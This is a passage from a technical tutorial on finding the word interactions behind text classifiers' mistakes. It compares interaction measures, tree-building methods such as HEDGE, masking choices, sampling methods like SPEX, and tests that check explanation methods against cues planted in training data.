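The figure's labels would make sense if v were the score of the predicted label. Die Zhang and colleagues use that score in their paper on trees, so the researchers may have used it here too, but this is unclear from their paper.

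The difference reverses the meaning of the result. Suppose the negative score in the three-word example is always the positive score with its sign changed. The four totals become −3, −3, 2 and 1, and the split "never / fails impress" goes from having the lowest total to having the highest. T is still 5, so an investigator can't tell from the checks on T which score was used. Swapping the two splits afterwards won't always fix the mistake, because a real classifier's label scores need not be exact opposites.

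The two definitions of v differ only on misclassified texts, because the true and predicted labels are the same when a text is classified correctly. A program that gives sensible explanations for correct predictions can therefore give explanations that point in the wrong direction for mistakes, which are the cases an investigator of errors cares about.

Before searching for word groups, an analyst should choose which output to explain and write down what a higher value means. For the Solaris review, the definition could be "v is the score of the negative label, so a higher value means more support for the mistake". Masking a word with an obvious effect, such as "glorious", is a quick way to check that the program computes v this way.

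### Building a tree from single words

The method of Die Zhang and colleagues does not require the user to choose a run of words. It starts with every word as a separate piece, merges the two neighbouring pieces that interact most strongly, and repeats this until the whole sentence is one piece. The merges form a tree, with single words at the bottom and the full sentence at the top.

To decide which pieces to merge, the program calculates a ratio for each pair of neighbours a and b:

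r(a, b) = |B_ab| / (|B_ab| + |B_left| + |B_right| + |φ_a| + |φ_b|)

B_ab is the interaction between the two pieces, measured with B from the previous section but leaving out interactions within either piece. B_left and B_right are the pieces' interactions with the neighbours on either side, and φ_a and φ_b are the pieces' Shapley values. The ratio is high when the two pieces affect the output mainly through their interaction with each other. Because the formula uses absolute values, a strong negative interaction favours merging as much as an equally strong positive one.

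In the three-word example, B is 5 for "never" and "fails". For "fails" and "impress" it is 0, because their joint effect is −1 when "never" is masked and +1 when it is visible. The Shapley values of "never" and "fails" were 1.17 and 0.17, so:

r(never, fails) = 5 / (5 + 0 + 1.17 + 0.17) = 0.79

The ratio for "fails" and "impress" is 0. The tree therefore joins "never fails" first and adds "impress" afterwards.

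This approach is greedy, meaning that the program takes the best merge available at each step and never undoes it. A bad early merge, such as one caused by a noisy estimate, stays in the tree and affects everything above it. In the experiments, the Shapley estimates became stable from about 1,000 samples, though BERT's were noisier than those of the other networks and needed more.

One of their examples is the phrase "a wildly inconsistent emotional experience", which the network correctly judged negative. "Emotional" counted as positive on its own. The tree first joined it to "inconsistent", and the pair counted as negative. The tree then added "a wildly" to the pair.

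Die Zhang and colleagues used their trees to understand networks in general and did not analyse misclassified reviews. But an investigator could also read the tree of a misclassified review, looking for the merge where the contribution changes in the wrong direction or fails to change when it should. In the Solaris review, the investigator could check whether "failure" stops counting as negative once it is merged with "glorious".

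To test the trees, the researchers wrote 2,048 functions of 11 variables, each with two levels of AND and OR operations. On average, the trees contained 97.8% of the true groups (recall), but the F1 score, which also penalises false groups, was only 45.3. Together, these figures imply that about 30% of the groups in the trees were correct.

Most of the surplus groups come from merging two pieces at a time. If a function links four neighbouring variables with AND, the tree needs three merges to join them, and only the last one produces the true group. No method that builds such trees could therefore reach an F1 score of 100. The group an investigator is looking for is probably somewhere in the tree, at least if the model behaves like these simple functions. But most of the other groups will be intermediate merges, so finding a phrase in the tree is only weak evidence that it is a cue.

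The trees bore little resemblance to the grammatical structure of the sentences. Die Zhang and colleagues compared them with the output of a parser, a program that divides sentences into grammatical phrases. On SST-2, BERT's trees had an F1 score of 17.7 when compared with the parser's, barely better than the 16.3 of random trees. They came closer on CoLA, where the task concerns grammar, scoring 36.1 compared with 15.1 for random trees.

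This appears to conflict with the claim by Hao Zhang and colleagues that BERT's groups "fit the syntactic structure parsing according to human knowledge". They observed that whole clauses and noun phrases usually stayed together, and that the boundaries tended to fall at commas and at words such as "and". The two papers use different methods, so both observations could be right. But the weak match deserves more weight because it was measured across a dataset, while the claim of a good fit rests on selected sentences. In either case, an investigator should not trust or discard a group based on whether it forms a neat phrase.

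### Cutting from the top down

HEDGE begins with the whole text as one piece. At each step, it measures the interaction between the two sides of every possible cut in the current pieces, then makes the cut where the interaction is lowest. It continues until only single words remain. To reduce computation, it lets only the nearest pieces vary as context when it measures an interaction.

The method explains the probability of the predicted label. It also scores each piece of text by masking everything else and subtracting the highest output for any other label from the output for the predicted label. This score is simple to calculate and measures how confidently the model would give the same label to that piece alone.

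On the invented scores, a cut after "never" would break an interaction of 3 − (−1) − (−1) = 5, while a cut before "impress" would break one of 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. HEDGE would therefore cut before "impress" and find the same phrase as the tree, "never fails".

Chen, Zheng and Ji use HEDGE to explain two mistakes by an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. In the first, the LSTM classified a negative review containing the words "bravura exercise in emptiness" as positive. HEDGE gave "bravura" a positive score and "emptiness" a negative one. It also showed that the LSTM had combined the words in the wrong direction, with "bravura exercise" turning "in emptiness" positive.

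The other mistake, on a positive review containing the phrase "not a bad", has a different cause. The LSTM missed the interaction between "not" and "bad", so the negative effect of "bad" decided the prediction. BERT treated the phrase as a unit and judged it correctly. The paper's appendix has a similar pair of results for "never fails", where only BERT combined the two words. These cases show that the model lacks a pattern it needs, which calls for a different repair from removing a bad one. It helps greatly to have a second model that gets the same sentence right, because the investigator can compare the two models' explanations.

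Chen, Zheng and Ji argue that cutting works better than merging because merging starts with many small pieces, which makes the early estimates less accurate, and early errors carry over into later steps. In their example, "a waste of good performance", merging did not join "waste" and "good" until the last step, while cutting found "waste of good" earlier.

Die Zhang and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking when they ran HEDGE on their AND and OR functions:

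| Method | F1, AND at first level | F1, OR at first level | Average F1 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction tree (merges) | 45.0 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 97.8 |
| HEDGE (cuts) | 46.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 49.9 |
| Merging by the highest pair interaction | 46.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 49.9 |
| Random trees | – | – | 13.2 | 27.8 |

HEDGE did slightly better than the interaction tree on half of the functions and found nothing on the other half, probably because of how it treats negative interactions. Variables linked by OR interact negatively, and HEDGE cuts where the interaction is lowest, so it separates them first. The third method in the table merges instead of cutting, but it has the same problem and exactly the same scores. In this test, the difference in scores came entirely from how a method handled the sign of an interaction, regardless of whether it merged or cut.

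In real reviews, "boring" and "disappointing" may each be enough to make a review negative. If so, they interact negatively for the negative label, and HEDGE will tend to separate them. It is better suited to phrases such as "not bad", whose words together have an effect that neither has alone.

Another comparison between the two methods is harder to interpret. To test HEDGE, Chen, Zheng and Ji scattered the words of each text's most important group to random positions and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. For BERT on SST-2, the average fall was 0.124. When Die Zhang and colleagues reimplemented HEDGE and repeated the test with their own BERT, they got 0.033 for HEDGE and 0.037 for their trees. HEDGE's result differed nearly fourfold between the two experiments, so the gap of 0.004 between the methods is hardly worth considering.

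Chen, Zheng and Ji also asked nine people to guess a model's prediction from the most important phrase HEDGE had found. The guesses matched the LSTM's predictions for 89% of 100 film reviews and BERT's for 75%. The LSTM was right on 87% of these reviews and BERT on 97%, so the test included only about 13 LSTM mistakes and three BERT mistakes. The results are better evidence of whether people can read explanations of correct predictions than of whether they can use explanations to understand errors.

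### Words that are not neighbours

All three methods consider only groups of consecutive words. Die Zhang and colleagues tested this restriction by checking whether any two non-adjacent pieces interacted more strongly than the pair their program merged. For BERT on SST-2, this almost never happened in the first three merges and happened in 3% of cases in the fourth and fifth. The rate reached 19% for the LSTM.

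Restricting the search to neighbouring words is therefore reasonable for BERT most of the time, but a sentence that fools the model may be an exception. In the Solaris review, "if" at the beginning and "glorious" near the end reverse the meaning of "is a failure". A method limited to neighbouring words cannot group these words without including nearly the whole sentence.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, criticised earlier methods for this restriction and proposed one that can group words from different parts of a text. *PE* (2024) describes their algorithm as time-consuming and presents a faster alternative. For a single suspicious sentence, an investigator can also test a particular combination by hand, for example by measuring the effect of "is a failure" with "if" and "glorious" visible and then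 with both masked.

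## Choices that change the result: output, masking, measure and budget

The result of even a simple manual test depends on which output the investigator records and what they replace the masked words with. The result of a full search also depends on the measure used to rank the word groups and the number of masked texts run.

### Which output to explain

To investigate a mistake, one can explain the true label's score, the predicted label's score or the gap between them. Explaining the true label's score shows what lowered it, while explaining the predicted label's score shows what supported the mistake. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding interactions with fewer model runs, describes the predicted label's score as a common choice for classifiers.

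Either score can mislead on its own, because the classifier's decision depends only on the gap between the two. Suppose that masking a phrase in the Solaris review raises the positive score from 1 to 2 and the negative score from 2 to 4. The phrase was helping the correct label, positive, because masking it lowers that label's probability from 0.27 to 0.12. The rise in the positive score alone would wrongly suggest that the phrase was hurting that label.

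The gap avoids this problem. It also makes choosing between the true and predicted labels less risky, because swapping them changes the sign of every interaction but not its size. For two labels, the gap equals the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2023) calculated the log-odds for the true label in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*.

With more than two labels, the investigator has to choose which wrong label's score to subtract from the correct label's score. In an image classification experiment, Butler and colleagues subtracted the highest score among the wrong labels. The highest-scoring wrong label can change from one masked input to the next, and each change can add interactions. To explain a particular mistake, it is simpler to subtract the score of the wrongly predicted label for every masked input.

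Probabilities are easy to read, but converting scores to probabilities creates interactions that the scores do not contain. Suppose two words each raise the gap by 2 points, independently of each other, from a starting point of 0. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88 with either word and to 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The words appear to counteract each other only because a probability cannot exceed 1. HEDGE and *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (Lu, Ma and Zhang, 2023) both explain probabilities.

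A classifier computes all its label scores in every run, so an investigator can save them all and compare the results without extra runs. If a word group has a large effect on one label's score but almost none on the gap between the wrong and correct labels' scores, it moved both scores by about the same amount and did not cause the mistake.

### What to put in place of a masked word

A classifier trained on ordinary reviews has had little or no training on sentences with half their words blanked out. Its output on such a sentence may depend partly on the text being broken, and an interaction calculated from that output may reflect the masking more than the review.

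Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) illustrate the problem with an extreme case in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. In their hypothetical example, someone trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. Every explanation compares the model's output for the word with its output for the mask token alone. The sentiment data never contained that token, so the model's output for it depends largely on the initial weights and training settings. Much of each explanation would therefore not reflect what the model learned from its data, although people expect explanations to do so.

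Hase and colleagues acknowledge that masking a word changes that particular model's output, so the measured effect is real. But it is doubtful that a change in the score shows the model learned to treat the word as evidence.

To compare ways of masking, they trained ten BERT classifiers and ten RoBERTa classifiers (a close relative of BERT) on each of two datasets, including SST-2. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell. The mask token and a method that blocks the model's attention to the removed words did best. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Hao Zhang and colleagues used zero vectors with the same model and dataset to explain the Solaris review, so their analysis would be worth repeating with the mask token.

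Accuracy is an imperfect test of how unusual a masked text is for a model. Hase and colleagues also tried averaging predictions over words a language model suggested for the gaps, and accuracy was often more than 10 points below the best method's. But a suggested word can add its own sentiment, which would lower accuracy even if the sentence looked normal.

To fix this, they added a masked copy of each text to the training data, with only 5% to 50% of its words left and the same label. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked texts and lowered their accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points on average. The method suits a classifier still in development. If the classifier is already in use, retraining it would leave the investigator explaining a new model, which may not make the same mistake.

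Researchers still disagree about the mask token. Qin and colleagues write that it removes a word's meaning from a language model's input "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) claims more narrowly that, for a model trained to fill in masked words at every position, the token came to mean that a position holds no information. It adds that autoregressive models, which generate text one word at a time, have no equivalent, and that zero vectors and padding are unlike their training inputs. BERT is somewhere in between because it was originally trained to predict masked words, but only a small part of each text was masked.

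Padding is the filler that makes short texts as long as the others in a batch. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes replacing masked words with padding as common practice when computing Shapley values for text classifiers. This is convenient because nearly every model has a padding token, but the token normally comes before or after a text, so a sentence with padding in the middle is unusual.

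Deleting a word sometimes leaves a natural sentence, such as "Her acting fails to impress", and a classifier's response to that sentence is some evidence of how it handles ordinary English. But deletion can also create new content. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of removing the "5" from "Age: 50", which leaves a person aged 0. Its method removes the whole field instead. The equivalent for a review would be to delete complete phrases and read some of the results.

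Replacing masked words with other words keeps the input looking like ordinary text. Lu and colleagues compared four kinds of replacement: random words from the training data, padding, and suggestions from two language models, one trained on the same reviews as the classifier. They deleted the 20% of words that each version ranked highest and measured how far the probability of the predicted label fell. With RoBERTa on SST-2, random words did best. The probability fell by 0.43, compared with 0.17 for padding. With the same classifier on longer Yelp reviews, suggestions from the general language model did best, at 0.15, and padding was again last, at 0.06. No option was best in every test, and the Yelp figures come from only 100 reviews.

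Ren and colleagues instead learn the stand-in values. Their argument starts from a function whose structure is known:

f = (p − 2)(q − 3), with p = 3 and q = 4

The output is 1. Setting p to 2 or q to 3 makes it 0, so 2 and 3 are the right stand-ins. With them, the only effect is an interaction of 1 between p and q. If both stand-ins are 1 instead, the fully masked output is 2, p has an effect of −4, q has an effect of −3, and the pair has an interaction of 6. These four numbers still add up to the output of 1, but the Shapley values are now −1 for p and 0 for q instead of 0.5 for each. Ren and colleagues prove that each wrong stand-in can double the number of interactions needed to describe such a function.

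The method searches for the stand-ins for masked inputs that leave the least interaction among small groups of inputs. On synthetic functions where the correct stand-ins were known, it found about 98% of them. However, the main tests used images, tables and synthetic functions, not text. Applying the method to a real network is also somewhat circular, because nobody knows the right stand-ins. If an investigator chooses the masking because it gives a short list of interactions, the short list is no longer evidence that the model is simple.

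A bad mask often shows up as a bias towards one label. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that detects a brain tumour in a scan but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the image are masked, with the tumour still visible. They measure this bias by comparing how often each label comes up before and after random masking:

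bias = Σ q ln(q / p)

The sum runs over the labels, p is a label's share of the predictions on complete inputs, and q is its share on masked ones. If the classifier labels half of a set of reviews negative when they are complete and 90% negative when they are masked, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. A value of 0 means masking left the shares unchanged.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias from masking without retraining the model. They multiply the label scores by a small matrix of weights and add a constant to each, fitting these numbers so that masked inputs get the same label as complete ones. The correction reduced the bias on medical images, tabular data and exam questions.

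The correction is less useful for interactions, because every interaction adds as many outputs as it subtracts. A constant therefore cancels out, and the weights only rescale and mix the interactions of the label scores. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each masking rate, which can change the interactions. But it still pulls the outputs for masked texts towards the label of the complete text, even when the masked words were the reason for that label.

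The most direct check is to repeat the search with a different kind of mask. If the search finds "humorless horror movie" as a group whether it hides words with the mask token, zero vectors or replacement words, the group is unlikely to be an artifact of any one masking method.

### Why measures disagree

Different measures can rank different groups of words first even when they use the same outputs. Suppose "raining cats and dogs" adds 16 points to a score when all four words are visible and nothing otherwise. The table shows the values four measures give to groups of these words. The next part of this section uses the Fourier coefficient, but only its size matters here.

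| Words in the group | AND interaction | Fourier coefficient (size) | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Three | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| All four | 16 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

The AND interaction masks everything outside the group, so only the full phrase gets a score. The Banzhaf and Shapley interactions average over the other words in the text, so parts of the phrase get some of the credit. A Fourier coefficient compares the masked texts that show an even number of the group's words with those that show an odd number:

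F(S) = (1 / 2^n) Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) v(T)

The sum runs over every set T of visible words in an n-word text, which spreads the phrase's effect evenly over its parts.

Suppose the review also contains "boring", which lowers the score by 3 whatever else is visible. Its AND interaction is −3, far smaller in size than the phrase's 16. But its Fourier coefficient has a size of 1.5, larger than that of any part of the phrase, because Fourier coefficients weight all masked texts equally and only one in 16 of those contains the whole phrase. The classifier made its mistake on the complete review, where masking "cats" changes the score by 16 and masking "boring" changes it by 3.

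It makes sense to search with Fourier coefficients and then rank the results with a measure that suits the question. Fourier coefficients resist noise, whereas AND interactions for long phrases amplify it. An investigator can also convert the coefficients into the other measures without running the model again. Butler and colleagues list the formulas, including one for OR interactions.

On real sentences, two measures can disagree even on the sign of an interaction. Lu and colleagues analysed "you might not buy the ideas", which BERT judged negative. Their measure gave "not" and "buy" an interaction of 0.08 in one direction and 0.04 in the other, while the Shapley interaction index gave −0.04. For "a waste of good performance", their measure ranked "waste" and "good" as the top pair, at 0.18. The Shapley index gave that pair −0.03 and ranked "a" and "waste" first.

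Lu and colleagues intended their measure to be asymmetric, so that the influence of "not" on "buy" could differ from that of "buy" on "not". But the measure subtracts what one word adds when the other is masked from what it adds when the other is visible, and this gives the same answer in both directions. In the earlier "never fails to impress" example, the result is 4 with "impress" masked and 6 with it visible, and swapping the roles of "never" and "fails" changes neither number. The difference between 0.08 and 0.04 must therefore come from sampling error (they estimated each value from 500 samples) or from a program that departs from the formula.

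Their measure found more influential words than five other methods. Since the formula has no direction, the more likely reasons are the replacement words and how it weights different contexts.

A measure that doesn't subtract a word's separate effect is directional, meaning its value depends on which of the two words is added second. With "impress" masked, "never" adds 3 points when "fails" is already visible, and "fails" adds 2 when "never" is already visible. These values differ because the separate effects are −1 for "never" and −2 for "fails". Subtracting them gives an interaction of 4 in either order. A directional measure can still be useful for studying an error, for example to find how far "failure" lowers the score of the Solaris review when "glorious" is visible.

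### How many masked texts to run

The Solaris review has 12 words and therefore 4,096 masked versions, which a modern computer can run through BERT quickly. Each extra word doubles the number of versions, so longer texts need a method that finds the important interactions from a sample of them.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, prove that no method can reliably pick out the influential words, or pairs of words, with fewer than a minimum number of runs. Picking out 3 influential words from 256 takes about 21 bits of information, because there are 2.8 million possible sets, and picking out 3 influential pairs takes about 42 bits. If, for illustration, each run supplied 0.1 bits, the minimum would be roughly 210 runs for the words and 420 for the pairs. In their experiments, standard methods for scoring single words still failed at some budgets above the minimum.

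SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, relies on most Fourier coefficients being close to zero:

1. Choose sets of masks in a pattern that turns the outputs into a few hundred sums, each mixing many coefficients. Because most coefficients are tiny, many sums contain only one large one.
2. Repeat the runs with certain words switched from visible to masked or the reverse. A sum dominated by one interaction changes sign if that interaction contains an odd number of the switched words.
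3. Read the sequence of signs as a code that identifies the words in the interaction. SPEX uses an error-correcting code, of the kind that protects digital messages, so it can tolerate some wrong signs.
4. Subtract the interactions found so far from the other sums, which may reveal more, and repeat.

ProxySPEX uses random masks instead. It fits many decision trees to the outputs, each correcting the errors left by the earlier trees. A tree might split first on whether "never" is visible and then on whether "fails" is. The program converts the trees into Fourier coefficients by taking half the sum and half the difference of the two branches at each split. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit. For a text of n words, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs.

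| Words | All masked versions | SPEX, main setting | ProxySPEX, largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 | 21,504 | 344 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21,504 | 692 |
| 256 | about 10^77 | 35,328 | 16,384 |

For a sentence as short as the Solaris review, SPEX at this setting would take more runs than trying every mask. It starts to take fewer at about 15 words. In tests on film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX to reach the same accuracy.

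The trees work best when a large interaction comes with smaller ones among the same words. They did poorly on an artificial function with ten five-word interactions and no smaller ones. Butler and colleagues removed one word at a time from the strongest interactions in 20 reviews, and more than 80% of the resulting groups were also among the strongest. Part of this pattern comes from the measure. "Raining cats and dogs" has no AND interactions among its parts, but its Fourier coefficients include every part.

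### Checking the fit with R-squared

Both papers test whether the interactions they find can predict the model's output on new masked versions of the same text. They report R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ (predicted output − actual output)² / Σ (actual output − average output)²

R² is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse than that. For the invented outputs of "never", "fails" and "impress", the best prediction from single words has an R² of 0.33. Adding the interaction between "never" and "fails" raises it to 0.97.

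Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with LIME and SHAP on 160 film reviews, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. LIME predicts the output by adding up single-word effects, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. The table shows the average R² for some of the length groups.

| Words in the review | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
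| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

SHAP's poor results are not very surprising because Shapley values divide up the output for the complete text and are not designed to predict the output for masked texts. LIME is a fairer comparison, and the gap between it and SPEX shows that interactions between words affect this classifier's output. On the shortest reviews, a method that tries every group of up to four words did as well as SPEX, but the computation it needs grows too fast for long texts.

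Butler and colleagues used the same classifier on 20 reviews of 256 to 512 words. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs better than a single-word method, and its lead grew with the number of runs. SPEX matched the single-word method only at the larger numbers of runs. ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy as SPEX in about a third of the time. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in runs because fitting the trees also takes time.

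A list of interactions needs a high R² to be trusted, but a list with a high R² can still miss what happens in the complete review. Random masks hide about half the words, so almost every test text made from a 256-word review lacks about 128 of them. The investigator should therefore also test the list on versions with only a few words masked, including the suspected phrase. R² also can't be used to detect whether masking itself distorted the classifier's outputs, because it measures only how well the list predicts those outputs.

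If R² is low, or the strongest groups change when the search uses a new set of random masks, the budget may be too small. Doubling the budget and comparing the results tests this. If R² stays low, the model's response may be too complex for the method.

### An error on an altered trolley problem

Kang and colleagues used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the usual trolley problem, a runaway trolley threatens five people, and pulling a lever would divert it but kill one other person. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever might strain the reader's muscles. The model had to answer "True or False: You should not pull the lever." The right answer is true, but the model answered false 92.1% of the time.

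Kang and colleagues explained the gap between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False", and masked words with an unknown-word token. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among those two occurrences, together with "pulling" and "lever". The researchers noted that these words are typical of the original problem and suggested that the model may be "over-fit", meaning that it had learned the familiar puzzle too closely to respond to the change.

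*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up test that replaced words with synonyms instead of masking them. Replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words cut the failure rate to nearly zero. This is much better evidence than the interaction score alone, because the edited prompts are ordinary English and the test measures a change in the model's answers.

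The test supports a local effect of the four words, but it does not show that all four are needed. Butler and colleagues do not report results for replacing only "pulling" and "lever", or four unrelated words. The broader claim of over-fitting is an inference from one prompt, and testing it would require other altered puzzles and some evidence about the training data.

Kang and colleagues also gave the prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. Its strongest interactions involved different words, including "you haven't yet" from the sentence about physical strain. Removing that sentence raised its accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives a reason for the correct answer. The two models failed about equally often on the same text, but a repair based on GPT-4o mini's four words might not help Llama much.

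## Tests with planted patterns: what explanations find and miss

Researchers can test whether explanations are faithful by planting a cue in the training data. They confirm that the trained model uses the cue, then check whether an explanation method ranks it first.

Explanation methods need testing because they often disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues ran four common methods on BERT's prediction for a film review containing the word "eastwood". One method gave that word the highest score in the review, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in the middle. A developer who suspected the classifier of basing its predictions on names in the reviews would not know which method to trust.

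### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings and colleagues planted cues in SST-2, in the longer IMDb film reviews and in a collection of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They enlarged each training set by 20% with copies of real texts, inserted invented words into the copies, and let those words decide the label. They used three kinds of cue:

- One word: #0 means one label and #1 means the other.
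- A word in context: #0 and #1 decide the label only if a third invented word is also in the text.
- An ordered pair: both #0 and #1 appear, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The two-word cues resemble some that classifiers learn without anyone planting them. BERT models trained on IMDb learn to ignore most of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", and the "3" alone would be a weak clue to the review's sentiment.

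Models trained on the enlarged data learned the planted cues. They were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts whose labels depended only on the cue, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. On ordinary texts, the cues lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so a developer who looked only at test accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The researchers then compared methods that score single words. Gradient methods measure how strongly the output reacts to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word. This gives many values per word, which the investigator must reduce to one, for example by taking their overall size or average. "Gradient times input" multiplies these values by the word's numbers and adds the results. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The last method, LIME,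 fits single-word effects to the outputs for copies of the text with some words masked.

The table shows precision on SST-2, the share of planted words that a method ranked at the top (first for single words, in the top two for the other cues).

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one word | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
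| Gradient, overall size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked texts | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method depended on the model. Gradient size found almost every planted word in BERT but only about half the words of a two-word cue in the LSTM. Gradient times input worked much better for the LSTM than for BERT. Success with simple cues also did not reliably predict success with harder ones. For the LSTM on IMDb, gradient times input found every single-word cue but only 35% of the words when the cue depended on context.

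Small settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Averaging the gradient's values instead of taking their size made the results much worse for BERT, probably because positive and negative values cancel out. On the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have to go about 70 words down the averaged ranking to find both words of a cue in context, but only two words down the ranking by size. Bastings and colleagues blame such settings for another team's poor result on SST-2, where gradient methods had found single planted words only 12% to 13% of the time.

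One variation closely resembles the Solaris mistake. The researchers built test texts in which the planted cue contradicted the original label, so that the model followed the cue against the meaning of the review. The methods did about as well as before. The size of the gradient is therefore a sensible first check for an investigator trying to explain why a fine-tuned BERT misclassified a text. Because it has no sign, it shows that BERT reacts to a word but not which label the word favours, which the investigator can find out by masking the word.

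These scores probably overstate how well the methods work. The planted cues decided the label every time, while a phrase such as "is a failure" only makes one label more likely, and other words are more likely to outrank a weaker cue. Each score also comes from a single training run. A method can also rank both words of an ordered pair at the top without showing that their order matters.

### Interaction methods on languages with known rules

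Bastings and colleagues left out methods that measure feature interactions. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, tested several of these methods on artificial languages. A network had to learn the rules of these languages from examples, whereas earlier researchers wrote synthetic functions by hand.

Small LSTMs were trained to tell valid strings of symbols from strings with one symbol changed, until the networks made no mistakes. In the simpler language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not. Only the interaction between those two symbols should matter. In the harder language, the strings consist of round and square brackets that have to nest correctly, and each bracket should interact most strongly with its partner.

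A method's score reflects how highly it ranks the true partner among all the other symbols. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5. The researchers also applied most of the methods to a RoBERTa model trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. No one knows the rules this model uses, so they checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on according to a parser.

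| Method | Brackets: zero vectors | Brackets: other bracket type | Brackets: replacements that fit the context | RoBERTa: zero vectors | RoBERTa: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking both symbols at once | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | – | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | – | – | – |

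To explain the Solaris review, Hao Zhang and colleagues replaced masked words with zero vectors and used B, which equals the Shapley interaction index for a pair of words. With zero vectors, that index did little better than guessing on the brackets. It scored perfectly when the researchers instead replaced each masked bracket with one of the other type, such as "(" with "[", but there is no obvious equivalent replacement for words in a film review.

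The choice of replacement could determine the result in the simpler language too. Archipelago scored 0.24 when the replacements came from valid strings and 1.00 when they came from invalid ones, while Integrated Hessians scored 1.00 and 0.31, respectively.

Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network with perfect accuracy must have learned the rules of the language. This does not quite follow for the brackets, because changing one bracket always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type, so a network that only counted brackets could also be right every time. The perfect scores in the table suggest that the network did match partners, since a network that only counted would treat all closing brackets of the same type alike. Still, researchers should rule out other ways of solving a task before they assume that a model follows a particular rule.

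Zero vectors were among the best choices for RoBERTa, even though they were among the worst for the brackets. Jumelet and Zuidema leave open whether tests on artificial languages fail to predict how a method behaves on a larger model or RoBERTa relies less on grammatical links than is assumed in the comparison. Either way, an investigator choosing a method for a particular classifier would do better to plant a cue in a copy of that classifier than to rely on scores from a different model.

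### Choosing a method for debugging

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, used planted cues to choose between explanation methods. In their text test, they added the sentence "I have watched this movie last year" to the end of some IMDb reviews and trained an LSTM to give those reviews a fixed label. They saved copies of the network during training, because a faithful method's explanations should highlight the planted sentence more as the network comes to depend on it. They also checked whether explanations changed accordingly as they showed the finished network more of the cue, and whether explanations stabilized as ordinary training did.

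Each test measures the correlation between the change in the model and the change in the explanations. On the film reviews, the average correlation over the three tests was 0.82 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for a variant that squares and averages the results for noisy copies of the input. Methods that only use a model's outputs, such as LIME, generally did worse than gradient methods on text and program code. But LIME did well in the experiments of Bastings and colleagues, so the choice of test also affects which method looks best.

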